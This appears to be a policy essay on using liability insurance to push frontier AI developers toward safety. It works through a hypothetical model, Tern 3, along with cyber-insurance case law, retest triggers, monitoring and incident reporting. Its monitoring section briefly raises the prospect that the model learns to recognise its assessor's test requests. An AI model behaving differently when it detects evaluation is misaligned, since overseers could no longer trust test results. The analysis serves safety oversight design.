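One insurer stated in its filing that it had set its rates "by analyzing the rates of the main competitors", which the researchers interpreted as using someone else's guess.

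Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, worked through 26 of the more detailed Californian schedules, after setting aside 40 filings with flat rates. One schedule can price the liability part of a policy for Marlow Parts, if Marlow has revenue of $40 million. The base rate is $3,502. A $25,000 deductible multiplies it by 0.95, a $2 million limit multiplies it by 1.132, and retail is an average-risk industry, so the premium comes to $3,766. (Marlow's $25,000 policy also covers its own losses, at the much higher prices that followed the ransomware surge.)

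The underwriter could then adjust the price at their discretion, often by a factor of 0.75 to 1.25. One such adjustment would put Marlow's premium between $2,825 and $4,708. Revenue affected the price far more, since some insurers charged their largest customers 100 times as much as their smallest.

The schedules still allowed security to change the premium a lot, because the factors multiply. With four security factors that each ran from 0.8 to 1.2, the worst applicant would pay about five times as much as the best. But a schedule shows only the permitted range, not how underwriters used it. Woods and colleagues left security out of their calculations because its value depended on the underwriter's judgement.

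Newer accounts support Schwarcz and Wolff's view that underwriters didn't use it much. Adam Abresch of the broker Acrisure told CIO Dive that customers with good detection software can get cover but don't always get a better price, a lower deductible or broader terms. Lockton's *Competitive forces remain dominant in cyber market* reports that even customers with "less-than-ideal risk profiles" were mostly renewing at flat or slightly lower prices in 2025. The broker IMA's *Cyber Markets in Focus Q2 2025* describes insurers offering extra coverage to keep customers who did not yet have robust security. In the small market for personal cyber policies, Jain, Hrle and Woods's *Insurance vs Digital Harm* found no evidence of discounts for antivirus software or multi-factor authentication.

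WTW's *Insurance Marketplace Realities 2025 Spring Update* (2025) says that a company's controls heavily influence underwriting decisions. This is consistent with the other evidence, because underwriting decisions include whether to offer cover at all. Security seems to have affected who could buy a policy more than what they paid for it.

Price can change behaviour when the insurer can see it. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once the monitoring started. But a car insurer can monitor every trip, and an insurer of frontier AI would see little of what happens between assessments.

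### The insurer's loss and the public's loss

Woods and colleagues set out the insurer's side as a formula. With no deductible, the insurer pays the covered loss or the limit, whichever is smaller. Its expected payment is the average of that amount over everything that could happen during the year, weighted by probability:

*expected payment = average of min(covered loss, limit)*

The public's expected loss is the average of the whole loss, including harm above the limit and harm that nobody can sue for. Trout accepts that liability, and therefore insurance, works poorly for harm that is spread thinly over many people or has no clear chain of causes.

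In an invented example, Tern 3 has a 5% chance each year of causing a $200 million loss and a 0.5% chance of causing a $20 billion one. The policy covers both losses with no deductible. At most one of them happens in a year, and courts always make Tern Labs pay in full. With a $500 million limit, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year for the smaller loss (5% of $200 million) and $2.5 million for the larger one (0.5% of $500 million), or $12.5 million in total. The public's expected loss is $10 million a year from the smaller loss and $100 million from the larger one (0.5% of $20 billion), or $110 million in total.

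Now suppose that a $3 million evaluation, and the repairs that follow it, would halve the chance of the catastrophe to 0.25%. The public saves $50 million a year. The insurer saves $1.25 million, so it won't pay for the evaluation. A higher limit changes its answer:

| Limit | Insurer's expected payment without the evaluation | Insurer's yearly saving from the evaluation | Public's yearly saving |
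|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5.5 million | $0.25 million | $50 million |
| $500 million | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | $50 million |
| $1.2 billion | $16 million | $3 million | $50 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion | $110 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The insurer breaks even at a limit of $1.2 billion, the $3 million cost of the evaluation divided by the 0.25% reduction in probability. Trout's proposed $2 billion mandate exceeds that. But an insurer with a $2 billion limit would still turn down a $6 million evaluation that reduced the probability by the same amount, even though the public would gain from paying anything up to $50 million for it.

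The insurer may also choose the wrong evaluation. If a different $3 million test would halve the chance of the $200 million loss, it would save $5 million a year for the insurer and the same for the public. With a $500 million limit, the insurer gains four times as much from this test as from the catastrophe test, while the public gains a tenth as much. An insurer left to itself would therefore probably become good at catching unwanted orders and leaked records.

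The premium would also do little to reward Tern Labs for paying for the evaluation. If investors want a 5% return on the $500 million they put at risk, the insurer needs $25 million a year for them on top of the $12.5 million in expected claims. Halving the chance of catastrophe cuts the total from $37.5 million to $36.25 million, a discount of about 3%. The discount is small because most of the premium pays for capital, and the insurer needs nearly as much capital for a safer model.

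Tern Labs has its own reason to pay for the evaluation, because it owes whatever the policy doesn't cover. If it has $20 billion to lose, the evaluation saves it an expected $48.75 million a year, and it should buy the evaluation whatever the insurer thinks. If it has only $300 million, and so is judgment-proof, the expected saving is just $750,000 a year. Splitting the bill with the insurer wouldn't make the evaluation worthwhile for them, because it costs $3 million and would save the two only $2 million combined.

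The gap is wider without the assumption of full liability. A court award of $10 billion would cost the insurer the same as one of $20 billion, since either would use up the $500 million limit. But if victims of a catastrophe would win only one time in five, the insurer's saving falls to $250,000, and the evaluation doesn't pay for itself until the limit reaches $6 billion.

### Rivals, sales targets, reinsurers and lawyers

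Competition makes the investment harder to recover. Say the insurer pays the $3 million anyway, expecting to save $1.25 million a year for three years. At the first renewal, a rival that has spent nothing can see that Tern 3 has become safer and offer to cover it for $1.25 million less. The insurer has to match the offer or lose the customer, and either way it keeps only the first year's saving. Trout takes this argument from the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, and adds that a customer whose risk has fallen may stop buying insurance. An insurance mandate would stop customers from dropping coverage, but a rival could still undercut the insurer.

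A sole insurer would keep more of the benefit, because it wouldn't lose Tern Labs at renewal and could apply what it learned to other developers. If the $3 million buys a test that works equally well on the models of five similar developers, it saves $6.25 million a year and pays for itself in about six months. Trout cites research finding that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses, including a study of public monopolies in Swiss housing insurance. But a house changes little over decades, while a test for Tern 3 may be out of date by Tern 4. A monopoly covering negligence claims would also have a reason to keep industry standards low, which Trout concedes elsewhere.

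Insurers that want to grow have another reason to skip the evaluation. WTW reports "intense competition" among cyber insurers with "aggressive growth goals". Trout expects insurers entering a competitive new market to sell small limits, do little modelling and wait for claims to come in. Some may even charge too little on purpose, to collect claims data faster than their rivals. OpenActTexts' *Premium Foundations* explains that in some markets the technical price, which is based on expected costs, is only one input to what insurers charge. In the example, Tern 3 causes no loss in 94.5% of years, so an underwriter who skips the evaluation to win the sale will nearly always appear to have been right.

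Reinsurance divides the benefit among more companies. If the insurer passes 80% of the policy to reinsurers, its saving from the evaluation drops to $250,000 a year and the reinsurers save $1 million. The reinsurers could require the evaluation as a condition of taking the risk, and one that backed several developers' policies would have some of the sole insurer's advantages. But someone has to organise this, and at this limit the total saving of $1.25 million a year is still less than the cost of the evaluation.

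The insurer may gain more by spending on lawyers than on any of this. If it spends $1 million a year on lawyers who halve the chance that a court holds Tern Labs liable, its expected payments fall by $6.25 million. This saves five times as much as the evaluation and costs a third as much, but it doesn't prevent any harm, and the victims go without the money. Schwarcz and Wolff see this pattern in cyber insurance, and Trout, who disagrees with them about much else, calls it the most severe way that regulation by insurance can fail. Trout also points to insurance against claims by employees, where one study found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued. Courts can even penalise the better choice, because they sometimes hold insurers liable when they have undertaken to give serious safety help.

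Clearer liability would leave the lawyers less to argue about. Trout gives the example of American workers' compensation, which from the 1910s made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Factories also got better machinery over those years, so insurers weren't responsible for the whole decline. But when employers have to pay for injuries regardless of fault, preventing them is usually the cheapest option. Schwarcz and Wolff respond to the same problem differently and would have regulators require audits and tests directly.

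### When a stricter audit pays

The formula assumes the insurer cares only about its average loss, which understates how much a large policy worries it. A single $500 million claim would take half the capital of an insurer with $1 billion, and regulators interfere more as an insurer's capital runs down. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate amount of attention. Research on pollution insurance is consistent with this. According to Trout, cover for frequent small pollution sometimes led to more of it, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them less likely. However, a policy can probably cover most of the cost of a leaking tank, but not most of the cost of a $20 billion catastrophe.

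An insurer also doesn't need an exact price to refuse cover. Cyber insurers demanded multi-factor authentication without knowing what it was worth, and Trout suggests that AI insurers could likewise require protection against prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material an AI system reads). Refusal can also benefit the public by preventing losses above the policy limit. If Tern 3's chance of causing the catastrophe is really 2%, refusing to cover it saves the insurer $10 million a year in expected catastrophe claims. If the refusal also keeps Tern 3 off the market, it saves the public $400 million.

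The insurer will set its safety threshold by its own losses. A rise in the chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 2% adds only $7.5 million to its expected claims, so it could raise the premium from $37.5 million to $45 million and still provide coverage. Tern Labs would probably pay. But the public's expected loss would rise by $300 million. A legislature that wanted the insurer to refuse in such a case would have to write the threshold into the law.

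Insurers can also refuse coverage for the wrong reason, to avoid the cost of assessing applicants. CSIS describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", excluding AI risks when they could have set standards for covering them.

Trout argues that even crude prices would help. A premium based on the scale of a developer's operations makes wide deployment more expensive, though it gives the developer no reason to take more care with each model. Trout thinks this would slow a race in which companies release too much too quickly. The effect looks weak for the richest developers, since a $120 million premium for $2 billion of cover is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. It would be much stronger for a small developer, or for a large one if the premium rose steeply with each new use of the model.

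*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) returns to Weil's idea that courts should add punitive damages to compensation for near misses, so that developers pay for some of the catastrophic risk while they still have the money. In the example, the part of the catastrophe above the $500 million limit costs the public an expected $97.5 million a year. To charge developers for all of it through the smaller accidents, courts would have to add $1.95 billion to every $200 million case. If the law let the policy cover punitive damages, which some American states forbid, the insurer would then owe its full limit after either kind of accident. An evaluation that halved the chance of both accidents would save the insurer $13.75 million a year and easily pay for itself. An evaluation that halved only the chance of the catastrophe would still save it $1.25 million a year.

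A strict audit is most likely to pay when the insurer uses it to sort applicants. Suppose one applicant in ten has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe and the other nine have the usual 0.5%. Covering the dangerous applicant at a $500 million limit adds $22.5 million a year to expected claims. Auditing all ten at $600,000 each costs $6 million, and an audit that catches 70% of dangerous models saves an average of $15.75 million. The insurer comes out well ahead even if it occasionally rejects a safe developer.

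Some evidence suggests that careful selection is profitable in cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues find that the best-performing quarter of large American cyber insurers consistently have loss ratios more than 20% below the market's. They attribute this to selection, required controls and advice to customers, as well as pricing. Luck must account for part of the gap, because the researchers picked this group for its good results. But the specialists Beazley and Corvus, which combine insurance with security services, also report low loss ratios.

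Sorting can also save an insurer a lot of money without benefiting the public, because a developer the insurer turns away can still buy cover from a rival or release the model uninsured.

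## Writing the policy conditions and keeping them true after release

An insurer that agrees to cover Tern 3 has to write its safety requirements into a contract. If Tern Labs later fails to meet one of them, it could lose a single claim, a few weeks of cover or the whole policy, depending on the legal form the insurer chose.

### Four ways to write a requirement

Suppose Marlow Parts' insurer wants multi-factor authentication on every remote login, but Marlow has forgotten the old backup server that needs only a password. The insurer can ask about logins on the application form and rely on the answer. It can require Marlow to turn on multi-factor authentication before it binds the policy, or to promise to keep it on all year. It can also exclude losses that result from a login without multi-factor authentication.

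The table compares two claims. In one, criminals get in through the server. In the other, an employee emails customer records to the wrong person, which no login control could have prevented.

| Form of the requirement | Attack through the server | Misdirected email |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in the application | Insurer may cancel the whole policy and pay nothing | Nothing, if the insurer has cancelled |
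| Task due before binding | No policy until Marlow does it | No policy until Marlow does it |
| Continuing duty | Insurer can usually refuse | Depends on the country and the wording |
| Exclusion | Insurer refuses | Insurer pays |

A false statement usually has the harshest result. The insurer can seek rescission, which cancels the policy from its start. Marlow would get its $25,000 premium back and have no cover for anything. Under *Misrepresentations and false warranties*, part of the Illinois insurance code, the false statement must appear in the policy or the written application, and it must either have been meant to deceive or have materially affected the risk. An honest mistake like Marlow's can therefore be enough for rescission.

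A developer would run this risk again at every renewal. Simpson Thacher's *Insurer entitled to rescission of policy based on material misrepresentations* (2025) describes how the company Call One asked its liability insurer in 2019 to pay for a whistleblower lawsuit and its settlement. An Illinois court let the insurer rescind the policy because of material misrepresentations in Call One's renewal application.

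Sending the insurer everything doesn't protect a developer either. British law requires a business to describe its risk clearly enough for a prudent insurer to follow. Mishcon de Reya's *The Insurance Act 2015 10 years on* notes that this discourages "data dumps". Tern Labs couldn't protect itself by handing over 50,000 pages of test transcripts with the one alarming result on page 31,000.

A continuing duty used to be almost as dangerous in Britain. Once a policyholder broke a warranty, a strict promise in the policy, the insurer owed nothing from then on, even if the problem was fixed the next day. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, a breach suspends cover only until the policyholder fixes it. If Marlow turns off multi-factor authentication on 1 March and restores it on 20 March, the insurer owes nothing for an attack on 10 March but must pay for a new one in April, unless the April loss began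 with a break-in during the gap. According to the law firm CMS, a policyholder who fits a burglar alarm after the policy's deadline may also get theft cover back, because the risk is now what both sides originally expected.

The Act also stops an insurer from relying on a breach that could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened. The official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* give the example of a house that has the wrong window lock and is damaged by a flood, where the insurer should still pay. For the same reason, the insurer would have to pay for Marlow's misdirected email.

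How the policy labels the duty can also matter. Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* explains that if the duty is a "condition precedent" to payment and the policyholder breaches it, the insurer can decline the claim while the policy continues for later ones. If a court decides the duty was an ordinary condition, the insurer must pay the claim and can only seek damages, which are rarely worth much.

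The Canadian city of Hamilton's insurer refused its cyberattack claim because the policy excluded losses where missing multi-factor authentication was the root cause. Criminals had disabled about 80% of the city's network in February 2024, and the response had cost C$18.3 million by July 2025, according to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025). The local broadcaster CHCH put the claim at $5 million. The city commissioned an outside review of the refusal and decided not to sue.

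Hamilton's insurer had asked for multi-factor authentication in late 2022, more than a year before the attack. The exclusion saved the insurer money, but it didn't get multi-factor authentication installed. Similarly, an exclusion for untested models would protect Tern Labs' insurer while an untested Tern 3 stayed on sale. Only a task due before binding can delay a release, and it doesn't apply to changes Tern Labs makes the following week. A policy for a frontier model therefore also needs a continuing duty.

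### Two disputes over cyber security promises

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, bought a cyber policy from Travelers that began on 4 April 2022. The policy was for $1 million, according to Reed Smith (2022). The chief executive had signed an application and a separate statement, both saying that ICS used multi-factor authentication for remote access and administrator accounts. In May, ransomware attackers reached one of ICS's servers.

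Travelers sued on 6 July. The complaint, summarised in H-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), alleged that ICS used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall. Travelers said it would not have issued the policy if it had known. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that when ICS applied, it disclosed a December 2020 attack in which criminals used an administrator's username and password, and said it had since improved its security. Travelers apparently still accepted a signed form as evidence that ICS used multi-factor authentication, which would have made a stolen password less useful.

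Seven weeks after the complaint, the two sides asked the court to declare the policy void "from its inception", with no cover for "any person or entity" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Each side paid its own legal costs. Because they agreed, the court never had to decide whether ICS's answers were false.

The other dispute lasted much longer. Columbia Casualty insured Cottage Health, a group of hospitals in southern California, for up to $10 million from 1 October 2013. According to a lawsuit by patients, anyone on the internet could read about 32,500 of their medical records from 8 October until early December.

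Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) compares the insurance application from Cottage, a hospital group, with what the insurer says it found. Cottage had answered that it replaced factory default settings, but Columbia alleged that a default setting had allowed anonymous access ever since Cottage installed the server's operating system. Cottage had also said it checked for security patches every week. Columbia alleged that some of its software was so old that patches no longer existed.

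Columbia cited three terms of its policy: an exclusion for any failure to "continuously implement" the controls in the application, a clause that made maintaining those controls a condition precedent to cover, and a right to rescind the policy over false answers. It wanted back the $4.125 million it had paid to settle the patients' lawsuit, plus more than $1 million in legal and emergency costs.

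The exclusion is very broad if a court reads it literally. A hospital group with thousands of computers will nearly always have missed a patch somewhere, and companies buy insurance partly to cover their own mistakes. The policy did make exceptions for employees who negligently bypassed a control and for replacement controls at least as effective as the originals.

No court appears to have decided whether Columbia could enforce the exclusion. A federal judge dismissed the first lawsuit in July 2015 because the policy required the parties to try mediation or arbitration before suing (Mintz, *Federal Court Dismisses (Without Prejudice) CNA's Cyber Insurance Lawsuit*, 2015). The ruling did not address the exclusion (Business Insurance, 2015). Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again, also asking to rescind the policy. The court paused that case in favor of a parallel one in state court, and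 Columbia appealed (Sistrunk, *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*, 2017). The appeal was still pending in September 2017, nearly four years after the breach (Mealey's, *Insurer court erred in abdicating its duty to exercise and retain jurisdiction*, 2017). Cottage separately paid California a $2 million penalty that November, according to Advisen.

### Paying victims when the developer broke the rules

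Cottage's patients did not have to wait for the coverage dispute to be resolved, because Columbia had funded their settlement while reserving the right to reclaim the money. Travelers' agreement with ICS left no insurance money for anyone. If an AI insurer could do what Travelers did after a disaster, a developer that had lied about an evaluation would lose its cover, and victims who had never seen the application might go unpaid.

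Suppose the developer with $300 million in assets has a $2 billion policy and causes $2 billion of harm. If the insurer rescinds the policy, the victims share at most $300 million, or 15 cents for each dollar they lost. If the insurer has to pay first and then reclaim what it can from the developer, the victims are paid in full and the insurer loses at least $1.7 billion.

Laws that make insurance compulsory often protect victims by limiting the insurer's defences. American trucking companies that cross state lines must prove they can pay for accidents, and most do so by adding a standard endorsement to their insurance policy. Under that endorsement, the federal trucking regulator's *MCS-90 Form* (FMCSA, 2024), the insurer agrees that no condition in the policy, "or violation thereof", relieves it from paying a final judgment. The trucking company must then reimburse the insurer for anything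 the policy would not otherwise have covered. The Tenth Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, described the endorsement as guaranteeing injured members of the public a minimum payment.

The guarantee pays only up to a stated amount and excludes the company's own employees and the cargo. An AI version could protect a hospital that a stranger attacks with the model but exclude the developer's own losses, and perhaps those of large business customers who negotiated their own contracts. Under eCFR's *§ 387.15 Forms*, the endorsement stays in force until someone formally ends it, and an insurer must give 35 days' notice to cancel. A regulator that received the same notice about an AI policy would have time to stop sales of the model before the cover ran out.

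Britain protects employees in a similar way. *The Employers' Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Regulations 1998* ban policy conditions that let an insurer refuse a claim because the employer failed to take reasonable care, or because of something it did or failed to do after the accident. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer that reported an incident three weeks late might owe its insurer money, but the insurer would still have to pay the victims.

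Insurers would charge more for policies they couldn't rescind, and a developer with few assets would have less to fear from lying. But Travelers could rely on a signed form because it could rescind the policy later. An insurer that must pay victims even if the developer lied has a much stronger reason to check the developer's claims before issuing the policy. If the insurance is meant to stop unsafe releases, those checks are worth a higher premium.

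### When a change needs a retest

Marlow might change its login settings once a year. Tern Labs could alter Tern 3 several times a week, by training it further, connecting it to new tools or adjusting its filters. The specimen requirement ends a test result early if a change "could affect" it, which is too vague for staff deciding on a Tuesday afternoon whether they may ship an update. The policy should list the changes that need a retest:

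| Event | What the assessor retests | What the public can use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including further training | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and unwanted actions | The previous build |
| New tools, such as making payments | The agent's behaviour with that tool | The previous build, without the tool |
| Wider access | Safeguards, at the level the larger group of users calls for | The model, for existing users only |
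| Weaker safeguards, such as a looser filter | Every attack that once worked, plus new ones | The model with its old safeguards |
| A serious incident or a new method of attack | The safeguard that failed | The model with the affected feature off |

Wider access belongs on the list even though it doesn't change the model. Suppose one person in a million is able and willing to do serious harm with Tern 3. The expected number of such people is 0.0005 among 500 vetted users and 200 among 200 million users.

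The assessor can't retest the model after every change. If Tern Labs makes 200 changes a year to one model and each needs 100 hours of testing, the work would occupy about 11 people full time. So Tern Labs should sort the changes itself using written rules and log all of them. The assessor reads the log and can order a retest within, say, two working days. If Tern Labs disagrees, the assessor's decision should stand until an arbitrator rules, because disputes can take months. Columbia and Cottage took seven months to get from a dismissed lawsuit to a failed mediation.

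Small changes also add up. If Tern 3's safeguards stop 99% of misuse attempts and each of ten updates lowers that by 0.2 percentage points, no single update looks serious, but together they raise the attackers' success rate from 1% to 3%. The policy should require each new build to be compared with the last one the assessor tested, not with the build just before it.

Urgent repairs need an exception, because otherwise Tern Labs would have to leave a known flaw in place while it waited for permission to fix it. The exception in Cottage's policy for a replacement "at least as effective" as the old control is a good starting point. Tern Labs could install a stronger filter at once and have the assessor test it within a week. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws a related idea from cybersecurity, a developer's continuing duty to monitor and patch its system.

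If Tern Labs breaks the retest rules, an insurer following the British approach would suspend its cover until it complied. That works tolerably for Marlow, which bears much of its own loss. With Tern 3, a suspension would leave the public uninsured during the weeks when an untested model was in use. A better rule would keep the cover running and require Tern Labs to go back to the last tested build within 24 hours. If Tern Labs refused, the insurer could notify the regulator, apply a much higher deductible and recover from Tern Labs what it paid on any claim that the untested change might have made more likely.

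Going back isn't possible with an open-weight model, since users keep their copies. An insurer would have to do all its testing before release.

### Watching a model in use

Cyber insurers can scan a policyholder's systems from outside all year without reading customer records. An AI insurer could do something similar by having its assessor open ordinary accounts and send Tern 3 the same test requests every night. This would quickly reveal a filter that had stopped working, but not what real criminals were doing with the model. Tern 3 might also learn to recognise the tests.

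Finding real misuse requires examining real conversations, which contain medical questions, unpublished company accounts and, in Marlow's case, the prices it pays its suppliers. Some business customers have contracts that forbid the developer from storing their conversations. Tern Labs also won't want an insurer that covers its competitors to learn how its filters work.

Tern Labs could run the monitoring itself and send the insurer only totals, such as the number of blocked requests and closed accounts. But totals are easy to misread, because a rise in blocked requests could mean more attackers or a better filter.

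The assessor can estimate the total amount of misuse by planting some of its own. Suppose it sends 200 harmful requests from ordinary-looking accounts in a month and Tern Labs' monitoring flags 150 of them, or 75%. If the monitoring also flagged 3,000 real attempts that month, there were probably about 4,000 in all. The estimate depends on how well the assessor imitates real attackers, but it doesn't require reading private conversations. For questions that do, the assessor could read a small sample on Tern Labs' premises, with names removed, and report only its conclusions.

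An insurer that asks for monitoring data also needs staff to read it, because under the *Insurance Act 2015* an insurer that waives a breach can lose its remedy. If the insurer receives monthly figures showing that a filter has failed, does nothing and keeps the premium, Tern Labs will argue that it waived the breach.

### Telling the insurer and the government

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's law sets a general deadline of 72 hours, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to Singer, Bateman and colleagues, SB 53 also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. The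 federal task force that demanded immediate reports in October also said it would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Eastland reports, but this was a warning, not a statute.

An insurer needs reports of more incidents than these laws cover. Much of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the law might not have required a report when Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during tests, although an insurer would want to study those events. The policy could require notice within 24 hours of any serious incident, whether or not anyone has been hurt, and a monthly list of near misses. Developers will leave things off the list if each entry raises their premium, so the insurer should agree not to raise it during the policy year because of an honest report.

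The date of notice also affects which year's policy pays. Cottage's policy covered claims made and reported during the policy period. If a criminal misuses Tern 3 in March and the victim sues after the policy ends in April, such a policy may pay nothing. Many liability policies solve this by treating an incident as a claim from the day the policyholder reports it, and an AI policy should do the same.

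Mandatory reports could also supply the claims data that insurers lack. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that early cyber policies mostly covered breaches of personal data because state laws required companies to report them, so insurers at least knew how often they happened. Congress did not pass a law broadly requiring reports of other attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that such reporting could have started twenty years earlier if regulators hadn't assumed that insurers would collect the data themselves.

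For AI, the reports would have to include how heavily people used the model and which safeguards were on. Twelve unauthorised payments in 10 million agent tasks is a rate a thousand times higher than twelve in 10 billion. A state agency could collect the reports in a standard form and give insurers a version without names. Hiding identities would be difficult with only five frontier developers, so insurers might have to sign confidentiality agreements to see the reports. If each developer reported ten near misses a year, insurers would have 50 new records a year to learn from, far more than rare large losses would provide.

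### One model from test to claim

Here is how these terms might work for Tern 3, with a $500 million limit and a $5 million deductible.

| Date | Event | Cover and public version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The assessor starts testing build 3.0.4 | No release cover; not on sale |
| 19 March | A tester gets usable help with a harmful task by splitting it across several conversations; the build fails | No release cover; not on sale |
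| 6 April | Tern Labs finishes a filter that compares conversations, inside its 21-day deadline | No release cover; not on sale |
| 16 April | Build 3.0.5 passes the retest | Result valid for 90 days |
| 20 April | The insurer binds a one-year policy and Tern Labs releases the model | Cover starts; 3.0.5 on sale |
| 8 June | Tern Labs wants to add a payment tool, which needs a retest | Cover continues; 3.0.5 stays on sale without the tool |
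| 22 June | The tool passes with a $200 cap on each payment | Cover extends to the new build, 3.1 |
| 13 July | Build 3.1 passes a full retest, two days before the April result expires | Result valid until 11 October |
| 3 August | An engineer loosens the new filter to reduce false alarms and doesn't log the change | Cover continues; the live model no longer matches the tested one |
| 14 August | Criminals use Tern 3 to break into a payroll company | Cover continues |
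| 17 August | The assessor's planted requests show that detection has fallen from 75% to 40%; Tern Labs restores the filter, searches its records and finds the break-in | Cover continues; tested build back in use |
| 18 August | Tern Labs notifies the insurer | The policy treats the incident as a claim from this date |
| February 2028 | The payroll company sues, and later settles for $60 million | The 2027 policy pays |

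The insurer pays the payroll company the full $60 million and collects the $5 million deductible from Tern Labs. If the engineer acted alone in changing the filter and the policy has an exception like Cottage's for an employee's negligence, the insurer bears the other $55 million. If a manager approved the change and skipped the retest to save time, the insurer can reclaim the $55 million from Tern Labs.
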